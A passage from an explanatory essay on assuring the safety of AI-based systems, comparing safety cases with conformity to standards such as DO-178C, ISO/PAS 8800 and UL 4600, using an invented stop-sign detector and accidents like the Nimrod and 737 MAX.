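| Calculation: combine numbers | A map that misses one sign in 1,000 and a camera that misses one in 200 together miss one in 200,000 | The map and the camera fail independently |
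| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to evidence | A detection rate of at least 95% rests on a test in which the network found 962 of 1,000 signs | The testers chose the signs at random from the right roads |

Defeaters weaken the argument most when they apply to its side claims. Snow defeats the third side claim, and a temporary roadworks sign that is missing from the map and unfamiliar to the network defeats the fourth. An ordinary diagram might leave out either assumption.

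Assurance 2.0 also draws on confirmation theory, which measures how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In an invented example, a network that works in real fog has a 90 percent chance of passing the haze test, and one that fails in real fog has a 60 percent chance. If a team starts out undecided, a pass raises the probability that the network works in fog only from 50 to 60 percent. If a network that fails in fog had just a 5 percent chance of passing a test on real fog photographs, a pass on that test would raise the probability to about 95 percent. A test that almost any network would pass is therefore weak evidence, however good the score.

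The goal is indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement of safety. Nobody can be certain of having reached this point, because there may be defeaters that nobody has identified. Reviewers can still check whether the team can name an affordable experiment that might change its mind, such as filming in Britain. If it can, its confidence is not yet indefeasible.

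Chen and colleagues see confirmation bias, measuring confidence and handling residual doubt as unsolved problems in Assurance 2.0, and think it also needs a standard way to divide claims. They propose dividing the work by life-cycle phase and then by six headings from manufacturing quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. For the labelling of stop signs, a team would use these headings to ask about the annotators, their software, their instructions, the images, the accuracy checks and the working conditions. A checklist like this should catch common omissions, but the aim of covering every relevant safety argument seems too ambitious, because a team could fill in all six headings without thinking of a stop sign held by a road worker.

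### Putting a number on confidence

A manager who has to approve the car might want a single number for how much to trust the whole argument. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate one, including Bayesian networks and belief functions, which can assign part of the total belief to "don't know". Typically, experts rate their confidence in each piece of evidence and each inference, and a formula combines these ratings into one for the top claim.

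The result can depend heavily on unmeasured relationships between the claims. Suppose the top claim requires every claim below it to be true, and experts are 99 percent sure of each one.

| Number of necessary claims | No two claims fail together | Claims fail independently | All claims fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 99% |

If confidence in the whole argument is calculated as if the claims were independent, a team that divides its argument into 100 careful claims and rates each at 99 percent scores 37 percent. A team that makes one vague claim and rates it at 99 percent scores 99 percent, despite doing less work.

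Averaging the ratings avoids this but causes a worse problem. Suppose an argument depends on four claims all being true. Experts rate three of them at 99 percent and the fourth, that the data represent British roads, at 10 percent. The average is about 77 percent, but the chance that all four are true can't be more than 10 percent.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the published techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an illustrative example with a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could give implausible answers in other cases. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether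 to put a critical system into service. Work on such methods continues, and *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) examines how they perform as arguments grow.

There is still a reasonable argument for expressing confidence as a number. People who approve a system already judge how confident they are, and if one writes 60 percent and a colleague writes 95, they can see a disagreement that the word "adequate" would hide. ISO/IEC/IEEE expects a case to state levels of confidence but accepts that they may be non-numerical, because not every claim concerns something measurable.

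Ratings are probably most useful for finding the claim that most needs work, and least trustworthy as a pass mark. They also differ from the 95 percent confidence attached to a test, which follows from the number of signs and misses if the sampling was sound. Mixing the two can lead a team to test too little. In the earlier calculation with conservative Bayesian inference, starting 90 percent confident instead of 80 percent meant the team needed about 9,000 fewer failure-free hours. If the higher figure is based only on an expert's rating of the argument, that rating has replaced those hours of testing.

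## What conformity shows and what a safety case shows

A company that claims conformity for its stop-sign detector is saying that it did everything the standard requires. If it presents a safety case, it is saying that the detector is safe enough for a particular car on particular roads. Either claim can be true while the other is false. The table compares conformity to a conventional standard with a safety case written without one, though most projects combine the two.

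| | Conformity with a standard | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Did the team fulfil every applicable requirement? | Is this system acceptably safe for this use in this environment? |
| Who chooses the methods | Mostly the committee | The developer |
| Who has to justify them | The committee, once, for all products | The developer, for each product |
| What counts as failure | An unmet requirement | A false claim, a gap in the reasoning or weak evidence |
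| Comparing products | Easy where the standard sets levels or limits | Hard, because claims and conditions differ |
| Cost | Fairly predictable, but may include work that adds little safety | Hard to predict, because each argument needs its own expert review |
| New technology | Poor fit until a committee knows what to require | Good fit, if the developer can find strong evidence |

Most of these differences come from who has to justify the methods. A committee debates once whether its requirements are good enough, and thousands of products then rely on the result. That makes conformity fairly easy to check, but the committee's reasoning holds only for products like those it had in mind. The developer of something new has to supply the reasoning, which takes more work.

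Two systems that conform to the same standard can be compared only on what the standard fixes. If the stopping functions of two blade machines both have safety integrity level 2, their failure rates must fall within the same range. But two detectors can both conform to ISO/PAS 8800 with very different limits, because each maker chooses its own.

A safety case can save money in principle, since the developer can skip work that doesn't reduce risk. Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* that these savings don't always occur in practice.

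A safety case also proves little until somebody has evaluated it. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) therefore drop the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" from the usual definition, so a document can be a safety case even if evaluation shows that it is none of the three.

### Prescriptive and goal-based requirements

A prescriptive requirement specifies the method to use, while a goal-based one specifies only the result. For example, the Canadian standard for concrete buildings requires engineers to calculate the bending moment on a footing by passing a vertical plane through it and adding up the moments of the forces on one side. A goal-based version might require only that the footing not crack under the expected load.

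Most safety standards contain both prescriptive and goal-based requirements. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, is less prescriptive than its reputation suggests. Holloway and Graydon found that almost none of the many activities it describes are essential to its logic, because an applicant may propose alternatives that achieve the same objectives. ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes even less. The closer a requirement is to a bare goal, the more a team has to argue that they have met it, so conforming to a goal-based standard can take much the same work as writing a safety case.

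It also matters whether a requirement concerns the product or the process. *On Software Certification*, by Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, contrasts software with a baby walker. Certifiers put the walker through precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes, but for software they mostly examine how people developed it. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes a large gap between evidence about the process and the integrity a safety function needs. A team can follow every practice for safety integrity level 3 without showing that its software fails less than once in 10 million hours. The paper proposes an explicit argument about the software itself to narrow the gap.

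### The argument behind DO-178C

The committee behind a standard must think its requirements lead to safety, even if it never writes down why. DO-178C gives few reasons for its objectives, so Holloway and Graydon, two NASA researchers working for the FAA, reconstructed the missing argument. They kept to the standard's own wording, speculated as little as possible, and didn't judge the argument until they had finished it.

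For Level D software, whose failure would have only a minor effect on the aircraft, the main argument looks roughly like this:

- Claim: The software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for Level D.
  - Assumption: A separate safety process has produced valid system requirements.
  - Claim: The high-level software requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements.
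    - Evidence: reviews showing that they comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to them.
  - Claim: The finished program satisfies the high-level requirements.
    - Evidence: tests showing, among other things, that it complies with them, copes with abnormal inputs and works on the target computer.

A second argument, for confidence in the first, rests on adequate planning, checks of the verification results, configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the certification authority.

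The main claim is about safety, but all the claims supporting it are about correctness. Holloway and Graydon think that moving from correctness to safety is justified in aviation because engineers outside the software team analyse the hazards and set the requirements. If those engineers get a requirement wrong, a team that conforms to DO-178C will correctly implement the wrong requirement. The same engineers assign the software level, so software that could cause a crash would get too little scrutiny if they mistakenly put it in Level D. A company that writes its own requirements, as many AI developers do, would get much less assurance from DO-178C alone.

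The reconstruction also lacks some of the reasons behind the standard's objectives. At Level C, the standard adds an objective that high-level requirements be verifiable, and at Level B, that they be compatible with the target computer. Neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why it adds them only at those levels. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. They generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but often disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why. In many places, Holloway and Graydon could write only that the evidence is sufficient for the level.

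Leaving the reasons for a standard's requirements unstated does little harm while each new program resembles earlier ones. It becomes a problem when a neural network replaces the program, because nobody can look up which reasons still apply. For example, measuring code coverage can still find code that serves no requirement in the software that runs the network, but it shows almost nothing about whether the tests explored the network's behaviour. A committee adapting the coverage objective to AI has to decide which of these was the objective's purpose.

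In *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid worked out how a team could gain confidence in the software of an aircraft's wheel-braking system, first with an assurance case and then with prescriptive guidelines. They concluded that the approaches complement each other, and that even a team following a prescriptive standard benefits from an argument for how its evidence supports the safety claims. Their study compares the reasoning in one example, so it can't show which approach finds more faults.

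Safety cases rely on standards too. The case for the stop-sign detector might cite conformity with ISO 26262 as evidence that hardware failures in the camera are rare, so the team doesn't have to make a separate argument for every chip. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* describes the use of both in British nuclear regulation, where operators must produce safety cases and the regulator's principles also call for compliance with appropriate software standards. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, considers a combination sensible because relying only on compliance overlooks the lack of consensus behind the standards, while relying only on an assurance case discards the experience they contain.

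### Standards that require a safety case

Some standards require a safety case. EN 50129, for electronic railway signalling, sets out what the case contains: a definition of the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion. ISO 26262 requires a safety case for a car's electronic systems, and the team builds the case from its work products. ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument for the car's AI.

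Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, explain why AI pushes standards in this direction. Meeting a long list of requirements isn't enough to show that the chosen technology is adequate for a particular use. They wrongly list TR 5469, a Technical Report, among the documents that require an argument.

An assessor can easily check that a safety case exists and has the right sections, but needs judgement to decide whether it is convincing. Locherer and colleagues want an argument that lets an assessor see that the risk is tolerable without testing the whole system again, examine each claim and its evidence separately, and find weaknesses easily. The drawback of examining claims separately is that a claim about the map and a claim about the camera may each look sound even though the map and the camera both miss the same temporary sign at roadworks.

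### UL 4600

UL 4600, which covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, relies on the safety case more than the other three standards do. The American safety organisation UL published the first edition in 2020, and the third, from March 2023, added autonomous lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

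The UL standard consists mainly of criteria for judging a safety case. It requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, but no particular development process. A team doesn't have to follow the V-model, and it may list hazards by any reasonable method.

Each clause states a requirement and lists prompts, which are points for the safety case to address. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* names the four grades of prompt. The table gives the broad meaning of each grade, with invented examples for the stop-sign detector.

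| Grade | What the team has to do | Possible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Address it in every safety case | Signs that the car fails to detect |
| Required | Address it unless it can't apply to this vehicle | Signs held by road crews |
| Highly recommended | Address it or give a good reason for leaving it out | Stickers and graffiti on signs |
| Recommended | Consider it, but leaving it out is acceptable | Pictures of signs on passing lorries |

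The prompts let a team learn from other people's mistakes without dictating the solution. A team that had never thought of hand-held signs would have to deal with them, but it could do so with more training images, a lower speed near roadworks or a remote operator. A shuttle that runs only inside a fenced factory might never encounter such signs, and its team could explain why the prompt doesn't apply.

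An assessor checks that the safety case covers the applicable prompts, that any omissions are justified, and that the evidence supports the claims. The developer checks its own work in a similar way. The second edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) calls this a "self-assessment" instead of a "self-audit".

UL 4600 requires the team to state how safe its vehicle needs to be, justify that figure and show that the vehicle achieves it. The standard does not score the vehicle's driving, set a maximum crash rate or include a driving test to pass. A single crash-rate limit could hardly suit every vehicle, since a 40-tonne lorry at 60 mph has 720 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne shuttle at 10 mph. Confirming that a vehicle met a usefully strict limit would also take an impractical amount of failure-free driving. If the standard used a fixed set of test scenes, developers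 could tune their cars to it.

Because of this flexibility, two vehicles can both conform even if one team accepts ten times as much risk as the other. The standard also leaves the decision to release a product to others. UL Standards & Engagement states that the standard sets no requirements for the ethics of that decision. Nat Beuse, who was head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and sat on the panel that approved UL 4600, said, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

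The scope published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and its lists of prompts as incomplete. A buyer should therefore ask to see the safety case as well as the claim of conformity.

### Objections to safety cases

In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), four software engineers, Maibaum, Wassyng and two colleagues, argue in detail for more prescriptive regulation. They like safety cases as a way to structure an argument, and they accept that a good process doesn't guarantee a good product. They suspect that certifiers check the process because the product is so hard to evaluate. But they want software regulation to become more like civil engineering, where standards specify materials, calculations and permitted assumptions in detail. For example, the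 Canadian standard requires the concrete in a thin shell to reach a strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days, which anyone with a test press can check.

Maibaum and colleagues worry most about the regulator. If every developer brings a different argument and different kinds of evidence, assessors have little chance to build up expertise, and they can't cope with hundreds of one-off cases. The critics expected templates to help, but probably not enough. Ready-made patterns have spread since then, including those in AMLAS, and UL 4600 gives assessors a common set of prompts. Two of the four critics, Lawford and Wassyng, later helped to develop a template based on the car standard, which Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues describe in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*. Templates make arguments easier to compare, though an assessor still has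 to judge what each developer puts into them.

A related objection, which is largely right, is that nobody has an objective, repeatable way to decide whether to accept a safety case. Engineers can test whether concrete reaches 20 megapascals, but no comparable measurement exists for an argument, and attempts to calculate confidence in arguments haven't produced one. Standards don't fully solve this problem either. Applicants under DO-178C report that different assessors demand different amounts of work, and Holloway and Graydon suggest that the standard's unstated reasons may be one cause.

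Maibaum and colleagues also argue that safety cases let software engineers avoid the hard work of establishing what they call normal design, which uses recognised methods, standard analyses and accepted measurements. Radical design lacks some of these, perhaps because the technology is untried. They want engineers to make software design normal, and they fear that regulators who accept any plausible argument remove the incentive to do so.

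By that definition, a neural network that recognises stop signs is still a radical design. The limit on concrete works because theory and long experience connect the strength of a sample to the safety of a building. No such theory connects a mean average precision of 0.90 to the number of stop signs a car will miss. A committee that prescribed 0.90 today would give regulators something easy to check, but no good reason to think that a network that met the threshold was safe. Maibaum and colleagues complain that most software standards rest on anecdotes.

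The proposal from Maibaum and colleagues makes more sense as a long-term aim. Once many teams have built stop-sign detectors and recorded how they fail, a committee could turn the methods that worked into requirements. Supporters of safety cases object that prescriptive requirements soon go out of date, but Maibaum and colleagues point out that civil engineers update their rules often, without chaos.

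Their objection about usefulness is easier to answer. A medical device in the United States has to be effective as well as safe, and these aims can conflict. For example, a car that stops at every red object would rarely miss a stop sign, but it would stop too often to be useful. An assurance case can include claims about both performance and safety, so the team can argue for both and explain how it balanced them.

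### A road condition that nobody listed

The team behind the stop-sign detector could meet every process requirement and still leave dew out of its input space. It could have Hawkins's six environmental features in that space, data and tests that cover them, an independent test team and a complete set of work products. On a clear autumn night, dew can form on a stop sign and scatter the headlight beams that the sign's surface normally reflects back towards the driver. The sign then looks almost black, even though there is no rain or fog and the sign is undamaged and in full view.

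If 1 percent of the signs that the car passes have dew on them and the network misses a fifth of those, the car misses one sign in 500 because of dew, which is 400 times the earlier limit of one in 200,000. Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem. A random sample of 1,000 signs would include about ten with dew, and the network would miss about two of them, well within the 38 misses that the test allows.

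A conformity assessor can check whether the team searched systematically for conditions that affect the camera, as ISO 21448 requires, but can't confirm that the search found everything. If a car later fails to stop at a dew-covered sign and hits someone, the team's claim of conformity remains true because the team still fulfilled every requirement.

A good safety case has a somewhat better chance of exposing the gap, because the team has to state that no condition beyond the six features matters, and a reviewer who drives at night might object. If nobody thinks of dew, the safety case will contain a false claim and look just as convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case itself among the most failure-prone steps in developing a critical system.

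The design can help more than either document. With the digital map from the earlier example, the camera is allowed to miss five signs in every 1,000, and dew causes only two of those misses. The team still doesn't know about dew, but the car meets its limit as long as other causes add no more than three misses and dew is no more common on signs missing from the map than on other signs. An argument for this design is stronger than one for the camera alone because it depends less on a complete list of conditions.

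### A persuasive argument without independent testing

At another company, the developers write an excellent safety case, with support for every claim and a justification for every assumption. The test report shows that the network found the sign in 98 percent of frames, above the required 95 percent. The developers took and labelled the photographs and wrote the scoring program themselves.

The scoring program ignores signs narrower than 20 pixels, because the annotators found small signs hard to label. With the camera described earlier, a stop sign reaches that width only at about 62 metres, which is less than the 71 metres the car needs to stop from 40 mph. The test therefore left out every frame from the stretch of road where the car has to start braking.

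If the network finds the sign in only 70 percent of those distant frames, its true score over the whole 80 metres is about 92 percent, and it fails. A reviewer would have little reason to suspect this, because the report uses the right measure and lists a score above the limit. Improving the argument wouldn't help, since the fault is in the evidence.

An assessor with a checklist would find the weakness quickly. At Levels A and B, DO-178C requires independence for some of its verification objectives, and the assessor only has to ask who did the work. Independent testers who wrote their own scoring program from the 80-metre requirement would probably include the distant signs and get 92 percent.

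This case supports Maibaum and colleagues' complaint that the producer supplies both the evidence and the argument. A developer under pressure can find a plausible reason to skip independent testing on any given occasion. A fixed rule requiring it removes that discretion, which is an advantage of prescription even for new technology.

### Which faults each approach catches

| Fault | Check for conformity | Review of the safety case |
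|---|---|---|
| The team skipped a required analysis | Catches it, because a work product is missing | May miss it if the argument never mentions the analysis |
| The developers tested their own work | Catches it if the standard requires independence | Catches it only if the reviewer asks |
| The team forgot a well-known hazard | Catches it if the standard lists the hazard | Depends on the reviewer's experience |
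| A required method is useless for neural networks | Misses it, because the team followed the method | Likely to catch it, because the team must explain what the result proves |
| The requirements are too weak to keep the car safe | Misses it unless the standard requires a justification | Likely to catch it, because the argument has to connect the requirements to the hazard |
| A road condition is missing from the list | Usually misses it | May catch it, if a reviewer questions the list |

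Conformity checks are best at catching omissions that other people have made before. Reviewing the argument in a safety case works better when the team did everything expected of it but the work doesn't support the conclusion. Both depend on honest records, and neither replaces testing by people who want to find faults.

Conformity will usually be enough for the blade machine. The hazard is familiar, engineers can read the code, and the relevant standards reflect long experience with similar machines. A separate safety case would mostly repeat the committee's reasoning. If the maker sells the machine for an unusual use, such as in a school workshop where children might reach under the cover, the maker should argue separately that the standard's assumptions still hold.

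A developer needs a safety case when no finished standard covers the technology. While ED-324/ARP6983 is a draft, for example, an aircraft manufacturer has to explain to the authority why its methods for a learned component are adequate. The ordinary software around that component should still conform to DO-178C, because otherwise the manufacturer would have to defend choices that the industry settled long ago.

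A stop-sign detector that can stop a car on a public road needs both conformity to standards and a safety case. The team should meet the standards for the hardware, the ordinary code and independent testing, and cite that conformity in the safety case. It can then focus the argument on what those standards don't settle, especially why the chosen limits are strict enough and why the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive.

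## Evidence on whether standards and safety cases make systems safer

Hardly anyone has measured whether standards and safety cases make cars safer, though advising a car maker to use both rests on the plausible assumption that they will. The evidence consists of close investigations of a few accidents, small studies of written arguments, interviews with engineers, and accident statistics that have several possible explanations.

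### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe.

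The Nimrod had a safety case, finished about 18 months earlier. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's project team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the Review in *Normalisation of Deviance*, published in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He also found that BAE Systems had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified" when it handed over its work.

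Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, it would have flown 300,000 hours in 30 years. Even with no catastrophic fires in that time, the rule from the discussion of testing would show only that the rate of such fires was below one in 100,000 hours. The fleet could still lose an aircraft about every ten years.

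The Nimrod safety case is strong evidence that a company and a ministry can spend years on a safety case and get almost no protection from it, which engineers call "paper safety". The Nimrod is much weaker evidence about safety cases in general, since the inquiry took place only because an aircraft crashed. If people writing another safety case notice a hot pipe near a fuel line and have it moved, no accident follows and nobody holds an inquiry.

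Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's finding that preparing the safety case with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss. He did not conclude that safety cases are useless. His judgement is reasonable, but he had the benefit of hindsight and knew which part of the aircraft to look at, while the people who wrote the safety case had to search all of it.

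### Fallacies in three published arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), looked for bad reasoning in safety cases without waiting for an accident. They found eight public examples and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each case and marked any faulty reasoning, then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies.

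| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Total, counting shared findings once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| A store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A single air traffic system for Europe | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Many of the fallacies were ordinary. In the first case, four statements were meant to support the claim that flight crew training was valid, but only one was about validity. The other three were reports that someone had specified parts of the training. In the third case, the argument was that the whole airspace would be safe if each region was safe, but it left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

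Only eight of the 45 fallacies were flagged by both reviewers. That count exaggerates their disagreement, because one faulty inference appeared 15 times in the first case and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. Counting it once leaves 31 fallacies, five of them flagged by both reviewers.

That overlap gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. Reviewer B found 12, and A had also found five of those, or about 42 percent. If A's 24 findings were also about 42 percent of the total, there were about 58 fallacies, and both reviewers missed about 27 of them. The true number could be higher, because both reviewers are more likely to spot obvious mistakes, which inflates the overlap. It could also be lower if other readers would reject some of the findings.

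The study has serious limits. Three safety cases are too few to show how common fallacies are, and the reviewers had expected to find them. Two of the cases were preliminary, and for those two the reviewers read only the diagrams, which filled 11 pages. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor, and the reviewers didn't assess whether these systems were safe or test whether systems with more fallacies in their safety cases have more accidents.

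Some researchers hope that computers could find such mistakes if engineers wrote their arguments in formal logic. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 20 papers that propose this and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any. None of the seven kinds of fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues found is strictly a fault of logical form, so a proof checker alone wouldn't catch them. For example, it would accept the step from "the network works in artificial haze" to "the network works in fog" if someone entered that step as a rule.

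### Studies of how people use assurance cases

NASA funded two broader studies. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described 12 uses of assurance cases in a range of industries and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Their second study, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), draws on a survey of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It sets out seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, with the evidence for and against each.

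Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) also interviewed nine practitioners for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, and Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed practitioners about how they decide whether to trust a case.

Interviews are useful for learning how a safety case might help. An engineer might remember adding a second sensor because she couldn't justify a claim about the first. But she can't know whether she would have added it anyway, and people who write safety cases for a living may well overestimate their value. Researchers can therefore use interviews to decide what to measure, but not to determine how much harm safety cases prevent.

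### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they will usually find some. Leveson would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

The Nimrod case fits this objection well. Haddon-Cave warned that people who use diagrams such as Goal Structuring Notation can assume that the aircraft is safe and then collect support for that conclusion. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered and rejected the idea. A new name would probably have made little difference, since a team that already thinks its aircraft is safe can be just as careless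 with a risk case.

One of the better replies from supporters of safety cases is that someone independent should challenge the argument. That is sensible, but appointing an adviser isn't enough. QinetiQ had this role on the Nimrod, and the main dangers still got through. Greenwell's two reviewers also found few of the same problems, which suggests that a single reviewer will miss a lot, however independent.

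Another reply is to write objections into the argument as defeaters, as in Assurance 2.0. This addresses Leveson's concern because engineers have to look for reasons they might be wrong. But a team that writes its own defeaters may choose ones that are easy to refute. The stop-sign team could raise the problem of a dirty lens, answer it by adding a washer, and never mention British hedges. Outsiders should therefore write some of the defeaters, and the team shouldn't be free to delete them.

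Supporters of safety cases can also point out that bias affects conformity with standards, since a team that wants a certificate has the same reason to write a lenient scoring program as a team that wants its safety case accepted. Leveson's alternative is also open to bias, because a company's own staff usually carry out the hazard analysis. But an analyst whose job is to find hazards has less reason to stop looking than an author whose job is to complete an argument for safety, so Leveson is probably right that safety cases are more prone to bias, though the size of the difference is unknown.

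An experiment could test whether reviewers find more flaws in a safety case when asked to look for them. Researchers could put ten known flaws into a safety case, ask half the reviewers to confirm that the argument is sound, and ask the other half to list ways it could be wrong. If the first group would find 50 percent of the flaws and the second 65 percent, the experiment would need about 170 independent judgements per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is 17 reviewers per group if each judges ten flaws, but probably several times as many in practice, because one person's judgements aren't independent of each other.

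Greenwell and colleagues planned a similar trial, with students and professional engineers, to see whether their list of fallacies helped reviewers. Graydon proposed others, including measuring how much assessors agree on whether evidence is sufficient. The main obstacle is recruitment. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), Graydon and Holloway note that professionals are hard to recruit and that students may not be representative. They suggest that companies could let employees take part during working hours, as they do for reviewing scientific papers.

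### Aviation software and the 737 MAX

Supporters of standards most often cite civil aviation. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure of verification, then the industry is very good at building software that meets its requirements, which is what DO-178C calls for.

It's harder to say how much of the credit belongs to DO-178C. Nearly all airliner software has to meet it or something equivalent, so there is no similar group of airliners without such a standard to compare against. Airlines also have trained pilots, backup systems, regular maintenance and thorough accident investigations. Graydon and Holloway add that developers' care may explain both their conformity to standards and the safety of their software. Several participants at the workshop behind their paper thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software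 if the standards disappeared.

This good record leaves out accidents in which software follows faulty requirements, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and the MCAS flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Its requirements allowed it to act on a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this fault to the validation of requirements.

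Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests hadn't included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. A pilot dealing with several warnings at once may take much longer to work out what is wrong.

Whether the accidents count against aviation standards depends on what those standards are for. DO-178C still has an excellent record if its purpose is to produce correct software, but the certification process as a whole failed badly if it is meant to produce safe aircraft. A safety case might have helped by making the assumption about pilots explicit, so that a reviewer could ask for evidence. But the assumptions in the Nimrod safety case also had to be justified, and nobody checked them properly.

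### Ways to test a standard

Graydon and Holloway's paper came out of a workshop in May 2014 on how to find out whether software safety standards work. They argue that anyone who accepts a system because it conforms to an untested standard is running an experiment, and that the experiment is "unplanned" if nobody collects the data needed to learn from it.

People also disagree about what "work" means. The workshop produced four main definitions:

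- The standard reduces and limits the uncertainty in a claim about the software.
- It makes developers less likely to make particular mistakes, or more likely to catch them.
- It teaches good practice or keeps incompetent developers out of the market.
- It gives certifiers the power to demand a safer design or block an unsafe one.

These definitions can give different answers for the same standard. A vague standard could work very well under the last definition if the certifiers are skilled and can refuse approval, but it would be of little use in an industry where companies assess themselves.

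Researchers must also decide whether to study the text of a standard, how companies apply it, or the combination of methods a team uses to conform to it. The text is easiest to obtain, but companies may interpret it in very different ways. Studying real projects captures those differences, though companies are often reluctant to share their records. The table applies the paper's four strategies to a standard for stop-sign detectors, using invented examples.

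| Strategy | Possible study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the overall effect | Compare crash rates for cars built to two different standards | Serious crashes are rare, and the cars differ in other ways |
| Test each part | See whether independent testers find more faults than developers do | Methods may work differently in combination |
| Test a necessary condition | Ask 20 assessors what the same requirement means | Agreement doesn't show that the requirement makes cars safer |
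| Check whether old problems disappear | Count labelling errors before and after a new edition | The new edition may cause other problems |

The third strategy is probably the best one to start with because it takes few resources and could quickly expose a bad requirement. Hawkins's requirement on false detections would make a good test because it can be read in two ways. If the assessors split between the two readings, the committee would know it had to rewrite the requirement.

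John McDermid, a British safety researcher, also proposed at the workshop testing whether standards work better at higher integrity levels. If software built to level 3 had as many dangerous faults as software built to level 1, the extra work would be hard to justify. The comparison would need consistent records, because one company may log every fault its programmers notice, while another logs only those it finds after the first round of testing.

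Results from older software may not apply to neural networks. Graydon and Holloway warn that a standard may work better for past systems than for new ones with more autonomy. For example, a ban on most backward jumps may once have prevented mistakes in low-level code, but it makes no sense in most modern programming languages. Measuring code coverage is similarly ill-suited to systems where a neural network replaces ordinary code.

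### Before-and-after comparisons

Serious accidents are usually too rare for the most obvious test of a safety rule, which is to count accidents before and after it takes effect. Suppose an industry has ten serious accidents in the five years before it adopts safety cases and five in the five years after. Even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, there would be about a 15 percent chance that five or fewer of the 15 accidents would fall in the second period.

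Timing also distorts before-and-after comparisons. Governments often introduce new rules after a disaster, so the period before the change tends to look unusually bad. Britain's rules for offshore oil platforms, for example, followed the Piper Alpha fire of 1988. Any count of deaths that includes 1988 in the "before" period will probably show a large fall, even if the new rules had no effect.

When an industry changes its safety rules after a disaster, other things change too. Companies replace old equipment, inspectors visit more often and workers take alarms more seriously. An analyst could compare the industry with a similar one that didn't change its rules, but companies in that industry will have heard about the disaster too. Industries also often adopt standards and safety cases together. ISO 26262 requires a safety case, so a fall in car accidents after its introduction couldn't show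 which of the two had helped.

### Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide some of the first large accident datasets for products that rely heavily on learned components. In 2023 Waymo, which runs a fleet in several American cities, described its approach to building a safety case. In 2025 its researchers published results for 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January of that year. They reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places.

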